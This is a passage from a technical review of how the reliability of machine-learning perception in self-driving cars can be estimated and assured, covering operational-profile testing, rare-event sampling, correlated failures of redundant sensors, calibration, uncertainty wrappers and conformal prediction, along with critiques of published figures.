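Zhao and colleagues attribute the low cell figures for the points to the robustness of those models. But they assume that the data come from the operational profile, and in that case the test error estimates the same probability as the weighted figure. A gap as large as 8.00% against 0.83% therefore needs another explanation. One likely cause is the cells that contain no recorded point. The method takes the model's own majority answer there as the correct label, so it records no failure if the model is wrong throughout such a cell. The profile may also be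 too smooth, since the bell curves in the main example had a width of 0.2, or 50 cells.

The published bounds are also hard to interpret. For the main example, the bound is 0.4899%, barely above the estimate of 0.4891%. It equals the estimate plus 1.96 times the printed variance, although the formula requires the square root of the variance. If the printed figure is a variance, the bound should be 0.88%. The column may instead contain standard deviations mislabelled as variances.

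The researchers could not test every cell for the images, so they used a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images, to reduce each image to 8 or 16 numbers. They divided this smaller space into cells and tested only the most frequent ones, 170,000 for MNIST and 23,000 for CIFAR-10. At the reported times per cell, the tests take about 20 hours of computing for MNIST and 43 for CIFAR-10. The researchers gave no confidence bound for these results.

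In the extended version of the method, Dong and colleagues test small regions around a random selection of recorded images and weight the results by the profile. This also gives a variance. They compared ordinary training with adversarial training, which uses images deliberately altered to mislead the model:

| Data | Training | Error on the test set | Estimated misclassification probability |
|---|---|---|---|
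| MNIST | Ordinary | 2.35% | 0.047% |
| MNIST | Adversarial | 2.12% | 0.018% |
| CIFAR-10 | Ordinary | 8.54% | 31.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Adversarial | 16.28% | 9.7% |

For ordinary training on MNIST, the estimate is 77 times lower than the 3.65% in the earlier paper, although the test error is the same. A developer could not base a safety claim on a number that changes this much with the estimation procedure. The new MNIST estimate uses 70,000 regions, which is also the number of images in the dataset. Since 60,000 of those images are training images, most of the regions probably surround images that the model was trained on.

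### An underwater vehicle and a ground robot

Dong and colleagues also applied the method to a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects equipment in a tank. Its camera detector had to recognise six objects, including a pipe, an oil barrel and the vehicle's docking cage. In a second case, a real wheeled robot had to recognise five traffic signs. The researchers plotted the resulting misclassification probabilities as curves and listed only the average precision on test data:

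| | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Underwater vehicle, mean of six objects | 0.917 | 0.854 |
| Docking cage | 0.911 | 0.715 |
| Ground robot, mean of five signs | 0.988 | 0.801 |
| One-way sign | 0.990 | 0.520 |

Adversarial training lowered the underwater vehicle's estimated probability of misclassification despite the loss of precision. The ground robot lost much more precision, and the researchers warn that such a loss can make the model less reliable overall. To estimate the cell size for the underwater vehicle, they removed all images with more than one object. Street images usually contain many objects, so *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* (2026) argues that measures designed for classifying whole images do not carry over directly to detectors.

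In a medical example with only 11 inputs, the method's estimate agreed with the estimate from a plain random sample of 100,000. This agreement supports the sampling arithmetic, but the example does not test whether the method can estimate a profile for camera images.

### Image dimensions, cell size and labels

Zhao et al. and Dong et al. acknowledge open problems, the largest of which is the number of dimensions. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels has 196,608 values, and splitting the range of each value in half would produce about 10⁵⁹⁰⁰⁰ cells. Almost all of them would be empty, so no one could estimate from a log how often each occurs. Compressing the images makes the profile easier to estimate, but small disturbances still have to be tested in the original pixels.

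Cell size is a problem because the minimum distance between inputs with different labels comes from the available data. New data may include two images with different labels that are closer than expected, and the tester then has to divide the space again. When one cell contains both labels, the method cautiously counts every input in it as a failure. The woman in the dark coat is a difficult case because, at dusk, an image with her in it may differ only slightly, in every pixel, from an image of the empty road. Separating the two images would require tiny cells in the region where a miss is most dangerous.

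The correct label of an empty cell is unknown. Using the model's own answer as the label is reasonable if the model is usually right there, but it hides the regions where the model does worst. People could label some of the empty cells, though this takes extra work.

Inside a cell, the method treats all inputs as equally likely, which suits random pixel noise better than real variation, such as a change of light, that alters many pixels together. The variance formula also assumes that the errors in the estimates are independent, but the cells' shares must add up to 1, so an overestimate for one cell means an underestimate for others. Dong and colleagues admit that this assumption is hard to justify, but doubt that any equally rigorous method could rely on weaker assumptions.

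### Searching for rare failures

When failures are very rare, random testing is inefficient because the model handles most of the inputs easily. Importance sampling draws more inputs from the regions where failures are likely and then corrects for the oversampling, as *Gradient-free Importance Sampling Scheme for Efficient Reliability Estimation* (2025) explains for engineering systems in general. Each failure counts with the weight p(x)/q(x), where p(x) is the probability of input x in use and q(x) is its probability in the test.

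Suppose one pedestrian in 1,000 appears in heavy snow, and the model misses 10% of those pedestrians and no others. The overall miss rate is 10⁻⁴, so a random sample of 10,000 pedestrians would contain one miss on average. If half the sample is drawn from heavy snow instead, it will contain about 500 misses. Each miss has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimated miss rate is 500 · 0.002 / 10,000 = 10⁻⁴. The standard error falls from about 100% of the estimate to about 4%.

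Importance sampling requires the tester to know where to look for failures. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) shows, in an example with three separate failure regions, that adaptive methods can easily overlook one of them, which biases the estimate. A common precaution is to draw a fixed share of the test inputs from the normal profile. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses such a mixture to bound the weights, which makes it possible to put a high-confidence limit on the failure probability. If half the inputs come from the normal profile, no failure can have a weight above 2. However, an unexpected failure region is still no easier to find than in an ordinary random test half the size.

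Subset simulation, also called multilevel splitting, breaks a rare event into a chain of more frequent ones (*Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, 2025). The method requires a score for how close an input is to causing a failure. The tester keeps the 10% of inputs closest to failure, generates similar ones, and repeats. Six stages with a probability of 0.1 each correspond to a failure probability of 10⁻⁶. With 1,000 inputs per stage, this takes 6,000 runs of the model. Plain random testing would need more than 18 million runs for the same precision, if the inputs within each stage of subset simulation were independent.

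Dong and colleagues use this technique inside their regions. They obtained a misclassification probability of 5.9 × 10⁻¹⁹ around one MNIST image. That figure is too small to check by random testing, and it applies only to small changes to the pixels of that image.

For a pedestrian detector, the confidence score of the person's box could show how close the model is to a miss, but if the network produces no box, the score can't guide the search. *SCARCE* (2026) replaces the hand-made score with one learned from data, based on how close an input's internal representation in a network is to those of known failures. It was designed for cases where experts cannot describe what failures look like. This is also true of perception, but the paper's example is language models that users trick into breaking safety rules. These sampling papers from 2025 and 2026 offer better general tools, but perception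 researchers still have to show that the tools work on realistic street scenes.

### From one image to one hour

The rate of dangerous failures per hour depends on how misses cluster in time, so even an accurate failure probability per image is not enough to calculate it. At ten frames per second, a model that misses 3 frames in 10,000 practically never loses a pedestrian for a full second if the misses are independent. If the misses always come in runs of ten consecutive frames, the model loses a pedestrian for a full second about once per hour with a pedestrian in view.

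In *Approach to Define the Reliability of Safety-Related Machine Learning Based Functions*, Si, Krini and colleagues propose accepting a pedestrian who is detected in at least two of three frames, and calculate that this raises a detector's average precision from 90.2% to 97.3%. Average precision is not the probability of detecting a person, and misses that persist across frames undermine this vote, as they do Pai's rule for "No Entry" signs. If 9.8% of frames are misses, and misses persist as they do in the Markov chain, the vote fails 9.7% of the time.

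Counting each pedestrian once avoids part of this problem. A test without failures gives a bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴ misses per pedestrian. At ten pedestrians an hour, the bound is 3 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, or one miss in about 330 hours. This hourly bound is 30,000 times the SIL 3 limit.

The product is a rate of dangerous failures only if "missed" means missed for long enough to be dangerous. Dong and colleagues count the frame in which an object first appears, which measures only whether the model classifies it correctly at that moment. A detector may miss a distant pedestrian at first but find her well before the car has to brake, or it may detect her at once and lose her later. Dong and colleagues say that locating objects, detecting them in time and tracking them each need their own reliability measures, which they leave for later work.

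## How much does a second sensor or model reduce the risk?

Tests of a single detector fall short of the SIL 3 limit by a factor of many thousands, so engineers add a second channel, which is another sensor with its own model. If a camera channel and a lidar channel each miss one object in 1,000, and their misses are independent, both miss the same object only once in a million. This also reduces the testing needed, because demonstrating a miss rate of one in a million directly takes 3 million objects without a miss, while demonstrating one in 1,000 for both channels takes about 3,700 objects per channel, at a combined confidence of 95%.

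### Inputs that are hard for both

Software engineers tried the same idea in the 1980s. Separate teams wrote programs to the same specification, in the hope that the programs would fail on different inputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) assigned each input x a difficulty θ(x), which is the probability that a program by a randomly chosen team fails on it. Two teams that work separately both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over all inputs, this gives

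P(both fail) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

The variance is zero only if all inputs are equally difficult. Otherwise, the programs fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, even if the teams that wrote them never communicated.

Littlewood and Miller (1989) let the two teams use different methods, so that the same input can have difficulty a(x) for one and b(x) for the other:

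P(both fail) = Σ P(x) · a(x) · b(x) = (mean of a) · (mean of b) + covariance of a and b

The covariance is positive if the same inputs tend to be hard for both methods. It is negative if inputs that are hard for one tend to be easy for the other, in which case the pair does better than independence predicts.

Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss an object with probability 0.0001 in 99% of situations and 0.09 in the other 1%. Each then misses one object in 1,000 on average. How often both miss depends on how far their hard situations overlap:

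| Hard situations shared by both channels | Both miss | Compared with independence |
|---|---|---|
| All | 8.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 81 times as often |
| One in ten | 8.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 8 times as often |
| As many as chance would produce | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | The same |
| None | 1.9 × 10⁻⁷ | One fifth as often |

The value in the first row is 0.99 · 0.0001² + 0.01 · 0.09². In that case, the second channel reduces misses by a factor of 12 instead of 1,000. Testing each channel separately would give the same results in all four rows.

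### How often networks fail together

Correlated failures are common in practice. *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS* (2020) calls this a robust result that experiments sponsored by NASA, the nuclear industry and others have replicated.

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, looked for the same effect in neural networks. They measured the correlation ρ between the failures of two networks. If each fails with a small probability p, then

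P(both fail) ≈ p² + ρ · p

For small p, ρ is roughly the probability that the second network fails when the first one has failed. In the first row of the table above, ρ is only 0.08.

The researchers trained pairs of small networks to classify handwritten letters and the CIFAR-10 photographs. They varied the training data, the architecture and the method of setting the initial weights:

| What differs between the two networks | Correlation, letters | Correlation, CIFAR-10 |
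|---|---|---|
| Nothing but chance | 0.71 | 0.73 |
| Architecture and initial weights | 0.71 | 0.74 |
| Training data | 0.58 | 0.66 |
| All three | 0.58 | 0.65 |

Changing the architecture made almost no difference, while separate training data helped somewhat. In the most diverse pairs, each network misread about 10.4% of the letters. Their errors had a correlation of 0.58, so both were wrong on about 6.5% of the letters, compared with 1.1% if their errors had been independent. In a group of five networks that each misread 9% of the letters, all five were wrong on about 4%, compared with 0.0006% if their errors had been independent.

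To see whether difficulty explained the correlation, Gottschalk and colleagues sorted the images into eight groups by how uncertain the networks were. If uncertainty captured difficulty well, the correlation within each group should be near zero. It fell to about 0.25 for the images the networks were most uncertain about but stayed close to 1 for those they were most confident about. Wrong labels may partly explain the high correlation, because two networks that both classify a mislabelled image correctly are counted as failing together.

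They also tried training networks to fail on different images by penalising a network for giving the same wrong answer as its partner. A strong penalty lowered the correlation on letters below 0.3, but average accuracy fell from 91% to about 72%. A mild penalty lowered the correlation to about 0.5 and improved the pair's combined accuracy by almost one percentage point.

Different views of the object helped more. When five networks each saw a three-dimensional digit from a different angle, the average correlation was about 0.25. All five were wrong in about 3% of cases, still about 30 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent.

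The researchers used toy images and caution that their results do not carry over directly to cameras, lidars and radars. There seem to be few published road measurements of how often a camera and a lidar miss the same people. In *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (on validating the perception of automated vehicles), Berk, Schubert and colleagues (2018) list the dependence between sensor technologies among the unsolved problems.

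### Common causes in a car

In a common-cause failure, a single cause disables several channels. The woman's dark coat could cause one, because it barely stands out in the camera image at dusk and reflects little laser light. A parked van would hide her from both sensors. If developers train both models on the same recordings, anyone the labellers overlooked may be missing from both sets of training examples.

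*Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) also describes equipment faults. A misaligned sensor places objects in the wrong position while appearing to work normally, and giving more weight to the better sensor does not correct this. Software can freeze or delay images before fusion. Wear and bad weather can together produce symptoms that look like ordinary clutter, which fault detectors designed for single faults may miss.

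Each kind of difference between channels protects only against particular faults. *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* describes separate hardware as protection against hardware failures, and different kinds of model as protection against the weaknesses of any one kind. Neither would help with a labelling error that both models learned. According to the white paper, dissimilarity is difficult to ensure for machine learning because it requires several workable solutions to the same problem.

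Running one network on several images, as in Pai's taxiing example, offers even less protection because its misses persist from image to image.

### From a perception target to a limit for each sensor

Berk and his co-authors at the Technical University of Munich and Audi derive a limit for each sensor from a target for the whole perception system. They assume the system accepts an object if at least k of n sensors report it. With three sensors and k = 2, the system misses an object when two or more sensors miss it.

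They first convert the hourly target into a probability per decision:

misses per hour = P(miss | object present) · P(object present) / Δt

Here Δt is the length of one decision in hours. It covers several measurement cycles because an error that lasts only one cycle seldom affects the car. The formula for ghosts is the same, with "object absent" in place of "object present".

The next step is to calculate how often several sensors miss the same object. For this, Berk and colleagues use the beta-binomial distribution. In effect, every situation has its own miss probability, which all the sensors share. This probability varies between situations according to a beta distribution with the parameters

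α = p · (1 − ρ) / ρ and β = (1 − p) · (1 − ρ) / ρ

where p is a sensor's average miss probability and ρ the correlation between any two sensors. This is Eckhardt and Lee's model with a specific distribution of difficulty. The last step is to solve for the p that just meets the target.

Suppose the target is 10⁻⁹ misses per hour, a decision takes half a second, and an object is present half the time. If two of three sensors must confirm an object, the formulas give these limits:

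| Correlation between sensors | Each sensor may miss an object once in |
|---|---|
| 0 | 900 hours |
| 0.01 | 30 million hours |
| 0.1 | 260 million hours |

If the sensors are independent, each one can be about a million times worse than the system as a whole. At a correlation of 0.1, each can be only about four times worse, so redundancy barely loosens the requirement on each sensor. Even a correlation of 0.01 makes the limit for each sensor more than 30,000 times stricter than for independent sensors.

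The model also gives all sensors the same limits and every pair the same correlation, although a camera may have more in common with a lidar than with a radar. It does not explicitly model mistakes in the fusion itself, such as matching a detection to the wrong object.

In an earlier paper, *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* (2017), Berk, Kroll and colleagues used a majority vote among sensors and found that test drives could demonstrate the reliability of a redundant system if its sensors' errors were only weakly dependent. They also separated the causes of errors by duration. A low sun or a gust of rain can make errors persist for a few seconds, while general weather changes the error rate for minutes or hours.

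*Reliability assessment of multi-sensor perception system in automated driving functions* (Qiu, Bazan and colleagues, 2021) uses a Markov model of three sensors that cover the same area, in which a sensor's error can depend both on its previous error and on the other sensors. Qiu and colleagues count misses and ghosts separately for different fields of view, which matters because an area that only one sensor covers has no redundancy. According to Yu and colleagues, they used the model to compare four fusion strategies with and without correlation, and the results showed that the analysis has to include correlation.

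### Testing the channels one by one

Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance systems, argued for separate sensing channels in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), the paper that introduced RSS. The paper's target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake per billion hours of driving. Testing that directly would take more than a billion hours, which is a year's driving for 3.3 million cars.

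Mobileye instead proposes three subsystems, engineered independently and based on different technologies. Each decides whether the situation is dangerous, and the majority wins. The argument does not require full independence. It assumes that any two subsystems make the same kind of mistake together at most c times as often as independent ones would:

P(both fail) ≤ c · p²

There are three pairs of subsystems and two kinds of mistake (misses and ghosts), so the probability of a wrong majority is at most 6cp². If c is close to 1, each subsystem may fail as often as about once in 77,000 hours, and a test needs on the order of 10⁵ examples instead of 10⁹.

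The paper gives physical reasons why c should be small. Radar works well in bad weather but can react to irrelevant metal objects, while a camera has the opposite strengths and weaknesses. Fog, heavy rain and snow affect both cameras and lidars, but a camera tends to miss objects, while a lidar may report ghosts because particles in the air reflect its light. Misses and ghosts are counted separately in the argument, so these errors are not added together.

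*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) also favours separate channels. If one system combines camera, radar and lidar to perceive the road, the sensors overlap but are not independent, because the system was designed to need all three. Two channels that can each drive the car alone provide a real backup. However, each channel may discard a weak signal that a joint network could have combined with one from another sensor to detect an object.

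Strigini calls diverse sensors essential but considers it hard to determine how much they help, although his group has developed some methods for this. Imperfect learning makes each channel highly likely to fail in specific situations. Developers do not know which situations these are, how much they overlap between channels, or how often the car will encounter them.

This difficulty is easy to miss if c is treated as a constant. In the example where both channels share all their hard situations, c is 81, which would increase the required testing only ninefold. But c is about 1 + ρ/p, so it grows as the channels improve unless the correlation ρ falls in proportion to p. If the correlation stays at 0.08 while each channel improves to one failure in 77,000 hours, c rises to about 6,200. The two channels would then fail together about once in a million hours, which is 1,000 times the target rate.

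Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that, under their most favourable assumptions, directly demonstrating that perception is safe enough would take 1.5 trillion labelled frames. With two channels, the number falls to 52 million if they are independent, but a correlation of just 0.01 raises it to 37 billion.

Proving that the correlation between two channels' misses is low enough takes about as much data as testing the whole system directly, because both tests depend on counting the objects that both channels miss, which are equally rare in either test. If each channel misses one object in 1,000, the formula for the correlation test gives a requirement of about 2.7 million objects at 95% confidence, compared with 3 million for the direct test.

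A developer who knows which situations are hard can collect this evidence faster through importance sampling. In the example with fully shared hard situations, 10,000 objects from those situations would produce about 81 joint misses, while 10,000 objects chosen at random would produce fewer than one.

Another proposal is to use the sensors to check one another. Berk and colleagues describe a statistical method that estimates each sensor's error rate from redundant sensors, without labelled data. *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) has the same aim for field tests. Such methods could use far more driving data than people can label. But if every sensor misses the same pedestrian, all their outputs show an empty road, so the estimate for the most dangerous errors depends on assumptions about how the sensors' errors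 are correlated.

Separate channels are still a good design, since even the fully correlated example has one-twelfth as many misses as a single channel. But a developer who tests the channels separately has evidence for p and still needs evidence for c.

### How many sensors must agree?

The fusion rule determines whether redundancy mainly prevents misses or false detections. If one sensor is enough to confirm an object, the system misses only objects that every sensor misses, but it accepts every sensor's false detections. If all sensors must agree, the system rejects most false detections but misses any object that even one sensor misses.

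Suppose three sensors each miss 1% of objects and each report a ghost in 1% of the checks where the road is empty. Berk and colleagues' beta-binomial model gives these error rates:

| Sensors needed | Misses, independent | Misses, correlation 0.1 | Ghosts, independent | Ghosts, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.0001% | 0.021% | 2.97% | 2.69% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.030% | 0.29% | 0.030% | 0.29% |
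| 3 of 3 | 2.97% | 2.69% | 0.0001% | 0.021% |

When a detection by one sensor is enough to report an object, correlation between the sensors' errors makes misses about 200 times as frequent but hardly reduces ghosts. Under the majority rule, correlation makes both misses and ghosts about ten times as frequent. In practice, ghosts may be less correlated than misses. Berk and colleagues point out that two sensors must place a ghost in a similar position before the fusion combines their detections into one object.

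The best rule also depends on how much harm each error would do. In a city, where missing a pedestrian is usually the greater danger, developers might let a single sensor trigger the brakes. On a motorway with another car close behind, there is more reason to require a second sensor to agree before braking.

The car can also respond in stages. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, a lidar that performs poorly in fog can make the car drive slowly, even though an emergency stop requires two subsystems to agree. At low speed, an unnecessary emergency stop is less likely to hurt anyone, and the car needs less distance to stop for a person it detects late.

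## Can the system estimate its own risk of error while it runs?

A car can slow down when fog degrades its lidar only if it can detect the problem. An average failure rate does not help, because it is the same at every moment. The earlier model misses one pedestrian in 1,000 by day and one in 20 at dusk. If a fifth of pedestrians appear at dusk, its overall miss rate is 1.1%, which is about eleven times too high at noon and nearly five times too low at dusk. With an estimate of the risk of error for the current input, the car could drive normally by day and more slowly at dusk.

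The error estimate must also arrive while there is still time to act on it. *Towards a Framework for Deep Learning Certification in Safety-Critical Applications* (2024) gives the example of a landing aircraft that uses a camera to locate the runway. The controller must decide in time whether to continue the approach or abort. A rough position is still useful if it comes with an estimate of its possible error, but underestimating that error could be catastrophic.

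### Stated confidence and observed accuracy

A detector is calibrated if 90% of the boxes with a stated confidence of 0.9 contain a real object, and likewise for every other value. Here is an invented test with 1,000 boxes:

| Stated confidence | Boxes | Real objects | Observed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 600 | 540 | 90% |
| 0.7 | 300 | 180 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 100 | 30 | 30% |

This detector is overconfident in the lower two rows. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between the first and last columns weighted by the number of boxes, is 5 percentage points. To correct the scores, a developer can use isotonic regression, which fits a curve that never falls from stated to observed values. Here it would replace 0.7 with 0.6 and 0.5 with 0.3.

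Besides being calibrated, confidence scores need to separate reliable boxes from doubtful ones. A detector that gave all 1,000 boxes a confidence of 0.75 would be perfectly calibrated on this test, but its scores would not separate the boxes at all. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0), takes both qualities into account, and lower is better. It is 0.154 for the detector in the table and 0.188 for the one that always states 0.75.

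A correction fitted in one set of conditions may not hold in another. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026) estimated the probability that each box from a camera detector marks a real object. Their preprint, *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, describes work in progress. They fitted the estimate on 21,831 images from BDD100K, a large set of driving recordings, and its expected calibration error on other BDD100K images was only 0.11 percentage points. In the foggy images of another dataset, DAWN, 17% of the boxes given a probability of about 9% marked real objects. A car that discarded such boxes would lose real objects almost twice as often as its developer expected.

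Calibration also covers only the boxes the detector reports. Even with the score threshold close to zero, the detector in the same study missed 11% to 18% of the objects. If the detector produces no box for the woman in the dark coat, there is no confidence score to calibrate.

### Ensembles and other estimates from inside the model

*Probabilistic Object Detection with Conformal Prediction* (Ries, Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of uncertainty. Epistemic uncertainty comes from what the model has not learned, and more training data can reduce it. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise in the input.

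A deep ensemble estimates epistemic uncertainty. The developer trains several networks from different random starting weights, runs them all on the same image and measures how much they disagree. If five networks give "pedestrian" scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the average is 0.58, and the wide spread is a sign that this average may be unreliable. Monte Carlo dropout imitates an ensemble by running one network several times with different parts randomly switched off. Both methods multiply the computing time, which limits their use in a moving car.

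Neither method guarantees anything about the error rate. They work only if the networks disagree where they are wrong, but Gottschalk and colleagues found a correlation of about 0.7 between the failures of networks that differed only by chance. Networks that miss the same object can agree that the road is empty. Ensembles can also badly underestimate errors in position. In a 2024 experiment by Timans and colleagues, which Taylor and colleagues summarise, a deep ensemble's intervals covered only 21% of the true boxes, against a target of 90%.

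Loss attenuation estimates the aleatoric kind in a single run. For each edge of a box, the network outputs a position μ and a variance σ², and training minimises

(y − μ)² / (2σ²) + ½ · ln σ²

where y is the true position. A large variance reduces the penalty for a large error, but the second term makes it costly when the error is small. The network therefore learns to state a large variance where its errors tend to be large. According to Ries and colleagues, these variances do rise with occlusion, distance and poor image quality, but the raw values are typically miscalibrated.

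### Uncertainty wrappers

An uncertainty wrapper estimates a model's error rate from outside, without changing the model. Kläs and his colleagues at the Fraunhofer institute IESE developed the idea. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) defines the aim as a dependable estimate, meaning an upper bound, at a stated confidence level, on the probability that the current output is wrong.

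Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, built such a wrapper for a network that classifies German traffic signs. They added nine kinds of disturbance to the images, including rain, darkness, haze and dirt on the lens, in combinations based on historical weather data and street locations. Building the wrapper took these steps:

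1. A decision tree splits the training images by their disturbances, so that images in the same group have similar error rates.
2. The developers sort separate calibration images into the groups and merge groups until each holds at least 200 images.
3. They count the errors in each group and calculate an upper bound on its error rate at 99.9% confidence.

While the system runs, the wrapper determines which disturbances are present, finds the matching group and returns that group's bound. A second part of the wrapper can check whether the car is still in the intended area, for instance from its GPS position.

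The guarantee is the binomial bound from the previous sections, applied to each group separately, so each group needs just as much data. If a group has 200 images and no errors, the lowest upper bound it supports on the error rate is 3.4% at 99.9% confidence. The guarantee also assumes that the calibration images in each group represent those the car will encounter, and that the car can recognise the conditions that define the groups.

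The network misclassified 7.89% of single images. A majority vote over the images from one approach lowered the error to 5.57% on average and to 3.69% by the tenth image. Groß and colleagues estimated the error of the vote with a second decision tree that received four more inputs, including how many earlier outputs agreed with the current majority. This wrapper assigned its lowest error bound, 0.72%, to 65.9% of the cases.

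That bound is probably too optimistic. It requires at least about 960 samples without an error, but the sign approaches in the calibration set came from only 392 recordings. The researchers made 28 copies of each recording with different simulated weather and used ten images from each copy, so they must have counted related images as separate samples. If only the recordings counted as independent, 392 without an error would support a bound of 1.7% at best.

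The experiment also shows what happens when a system combines estimates over time by simple rules:

| Estimate for the majority vote | Brier score | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|
| Bound for the latest image only | 0.0498 | 0.00004 |
| Product of the bounds for all images | 0.0490 | 0.0056 |
| Lowest bound so far | 0.0481 | 0.0002 |
| Highest bound so far | 0.0588 | Below 0.000001 |
| Wrapper with facts about earlier images | 0.0356 | 0 |

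Overconfidence here is the part of the Brier score that comes from understating the error rate. Multiplying the bounds assumes that errors are independent. Multiplying ten bounds of 7.89% gives an estimated error probability of about 10⁻¹¹, but the vote was still wrong in 3.69% of cases at the tenth image. Yet the product has a better Brier score than the cautious rule, which keeps the highest bound, so a developer who looked only at that score would choose the more dangerous estimate.

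*Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis* (Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance, 2025) proposes a Bayesian network that combines critical conditions, identified through a hazard analysis and fault trees, with the uncertainties of the model and its data. The car updates the network with what it observes, and the network outputs an expected performance with a variance. The case study is object detection in automated valet parking.

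### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction changes the output instead of attaching an error rate to it. It enlarges a box, or adds labels to a set, until the result covers the truth at a rate the developer has chosen. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) points out that the method works with any trained model and requires no assumption about how the model's errors are distributed.

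Suppose the true left edge of a box should fall within a margin around the predicted edge at least 90% of the time, so the permitted failure rate α is 0.1. The developer measures the error of the left edge on n calibration boxes and sorts the errors from smallest to largest. The margin is the error with rank (n + 1) · (1 − α), rounded up. With 99 boxes, it is the 90th smallest error. If that error is 12 pixels, the system adds 12 pixels on either side of every predicted left edge.

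If the new box comes from the same source as the 99 others, its error is equally likely to have any of the 100 possible ranks, so it has a 90% chance of being among the 90 smallest. This guarantee requires exchangeability, meaning that reordering the calibration and new data does not change their probability. That condition no longer holds when a car has just driven into fog, and *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) notes that coverage may then fail.

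If each of a box's four edges fails at most 10% of the time, the whole box is only guaranteed to be correct at least 60% of the time. To raise that guarantee to 90%, each edge must fail at most 2.5% of the time.

For labels, the system builds a set by adding classes from the highest score down until their scores add up to at least a calibrated threshold. With scores of 0.84 for "pedestrian", 0.11 for "cyclist" and 0.04 for "car" and a threshold of 0.9, the set contains "pedestrian" and "cyclist", and a planner could then prepare for both.

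Ries and colleagues applied the method to a camera detector on three driving datasets, with 10% permitted failures per edge:

| Dataset | Guaranteed | True box fully inside, fixed margins | True box fully inside, scaled margins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 60% | 75% | 72% |
| BDD | 60% | 74% | 72% |
| CODA | 60% | 72% | 70% |

The scaled margins grow and shrink with the variances from loss attenuation. They produce tighter boxes, and on KITTI the average overlap with the true box rose from 75.0% to 80.4%. The guarantee also held on CODA, even though the detector used there was trained on BDD. But the researchers split each dataset at random into calibration and test data, so the margins for CODA came from CODA itself. A car that enters unfamiliar surroundings has no such calibration data.

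Coverage is a stricter test of a box than ordinary accuracy. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (2025) scored runway detectors with a version of mAP that counts a box only if it contains the whole runway. Two detectors scored 0.77% and 1.31% when their boxes were not adjusted.

Conformal prediction needs very large calibration sets to reach very low failure rates. For a failure rate of α, it needs at least 1/α − 1 calibration objects, or about 100 million when α is 10⁻⁸. With exactly the minimum number, the margin would equal the largest error among them.

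Jöckel, Kläs and colleagues compared wrappers, conformal prediction and an estimate from inside the model. They found that wrappers gave the most reliable error probabilities for single outputs, a task conformal prediction was not designed for. For sets of labels, combining wrappers with conformal prediction worked best, because the combination adapted better to the situation and kept coverage more even across conditions.

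### Missed objects and conformal thresholds

Margins around boxes do not help with an object that has no box. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (2025) therefore first calibrates the score threshold itself, so that missed objects count towards the guarantee. The permitted quantity is now the average share of objects missed per image. If R(τ) is that share on n calibration images at threshold τ, the developer chooses the highest τ for which

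n/(n + 1) · R(τ) + 1/(n + 1) ≤ α

With 99 calibration images and a permitted miss rate of 20%, the detector may miss up to 19.2% on those images. The difference allows for the worst possible result on the next image.

The lower threshold needed for this guarantee lets through more false detections. Lowering the threshold also can't recover objects that the detector never finds. If the detector misses 11% of the objects at every threshold, no threshold can guarantee a miss rate of 10%.

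### Guarantees that hold only on average

A conformal guarantee of 90% is an average over all inputs. If 2% of the calibration images show fog, the average can still reach 90% with zero coverage in fog and 91.8% coverage elsewhere. Taylor and colleagues measured how miss rates varied by condition when the permitted rate was 20%. On DAWN, a single threshold for all weather gave a miss rate of 25.1% in fog, and the rate in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of 200 random splits of the data. On BDD100K, a threshold calibrated on clear days gave miss rates of 28% to 36% at night.

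Using a separate threshold for each condition brought every condition back within the limit. These thresholds produced 1.6 to 6.2 false detections per image in the DAWN weather groups, but 43 to 117 per image at night on BDD100K. A car could not brake for all of those, so the guarantee would be of little practical use at night.

The guaranteed coverage is also an average over possible calibration sets, so a single predictor can fall below it, especially when calibration data are scarce. With 99 calibration boxes and a target of 90%, about 6% of predictors built this way would cover less than 85% of new boxes. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes a guarantee for the specific predictor a developer has.

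Dividing the data into groups, as wrappers do, makes a guarantee more specific, but the groups soon become too small. Ten conditions, each present or absent, make 1,024 groups. At 200 images per group, that requires more than 200,000 images for bounds no better than 3.4%. The car must also recognise which group it is in, and the camera-based weather estimators that Taylor and colleagues tried did not reliably identify fog.

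The system cannot recognise some groups while it runs. It can observe light and rain without detecting a pedestrian, but not a dark coat. A wrapper could therefore apply a stricter bound for people in dark coats only if another part of the system had already detected the pedestrian. Otherwise, the pedestrian's risk remains part of the average for dusk.

### From run-time estimates to a quantitative argument

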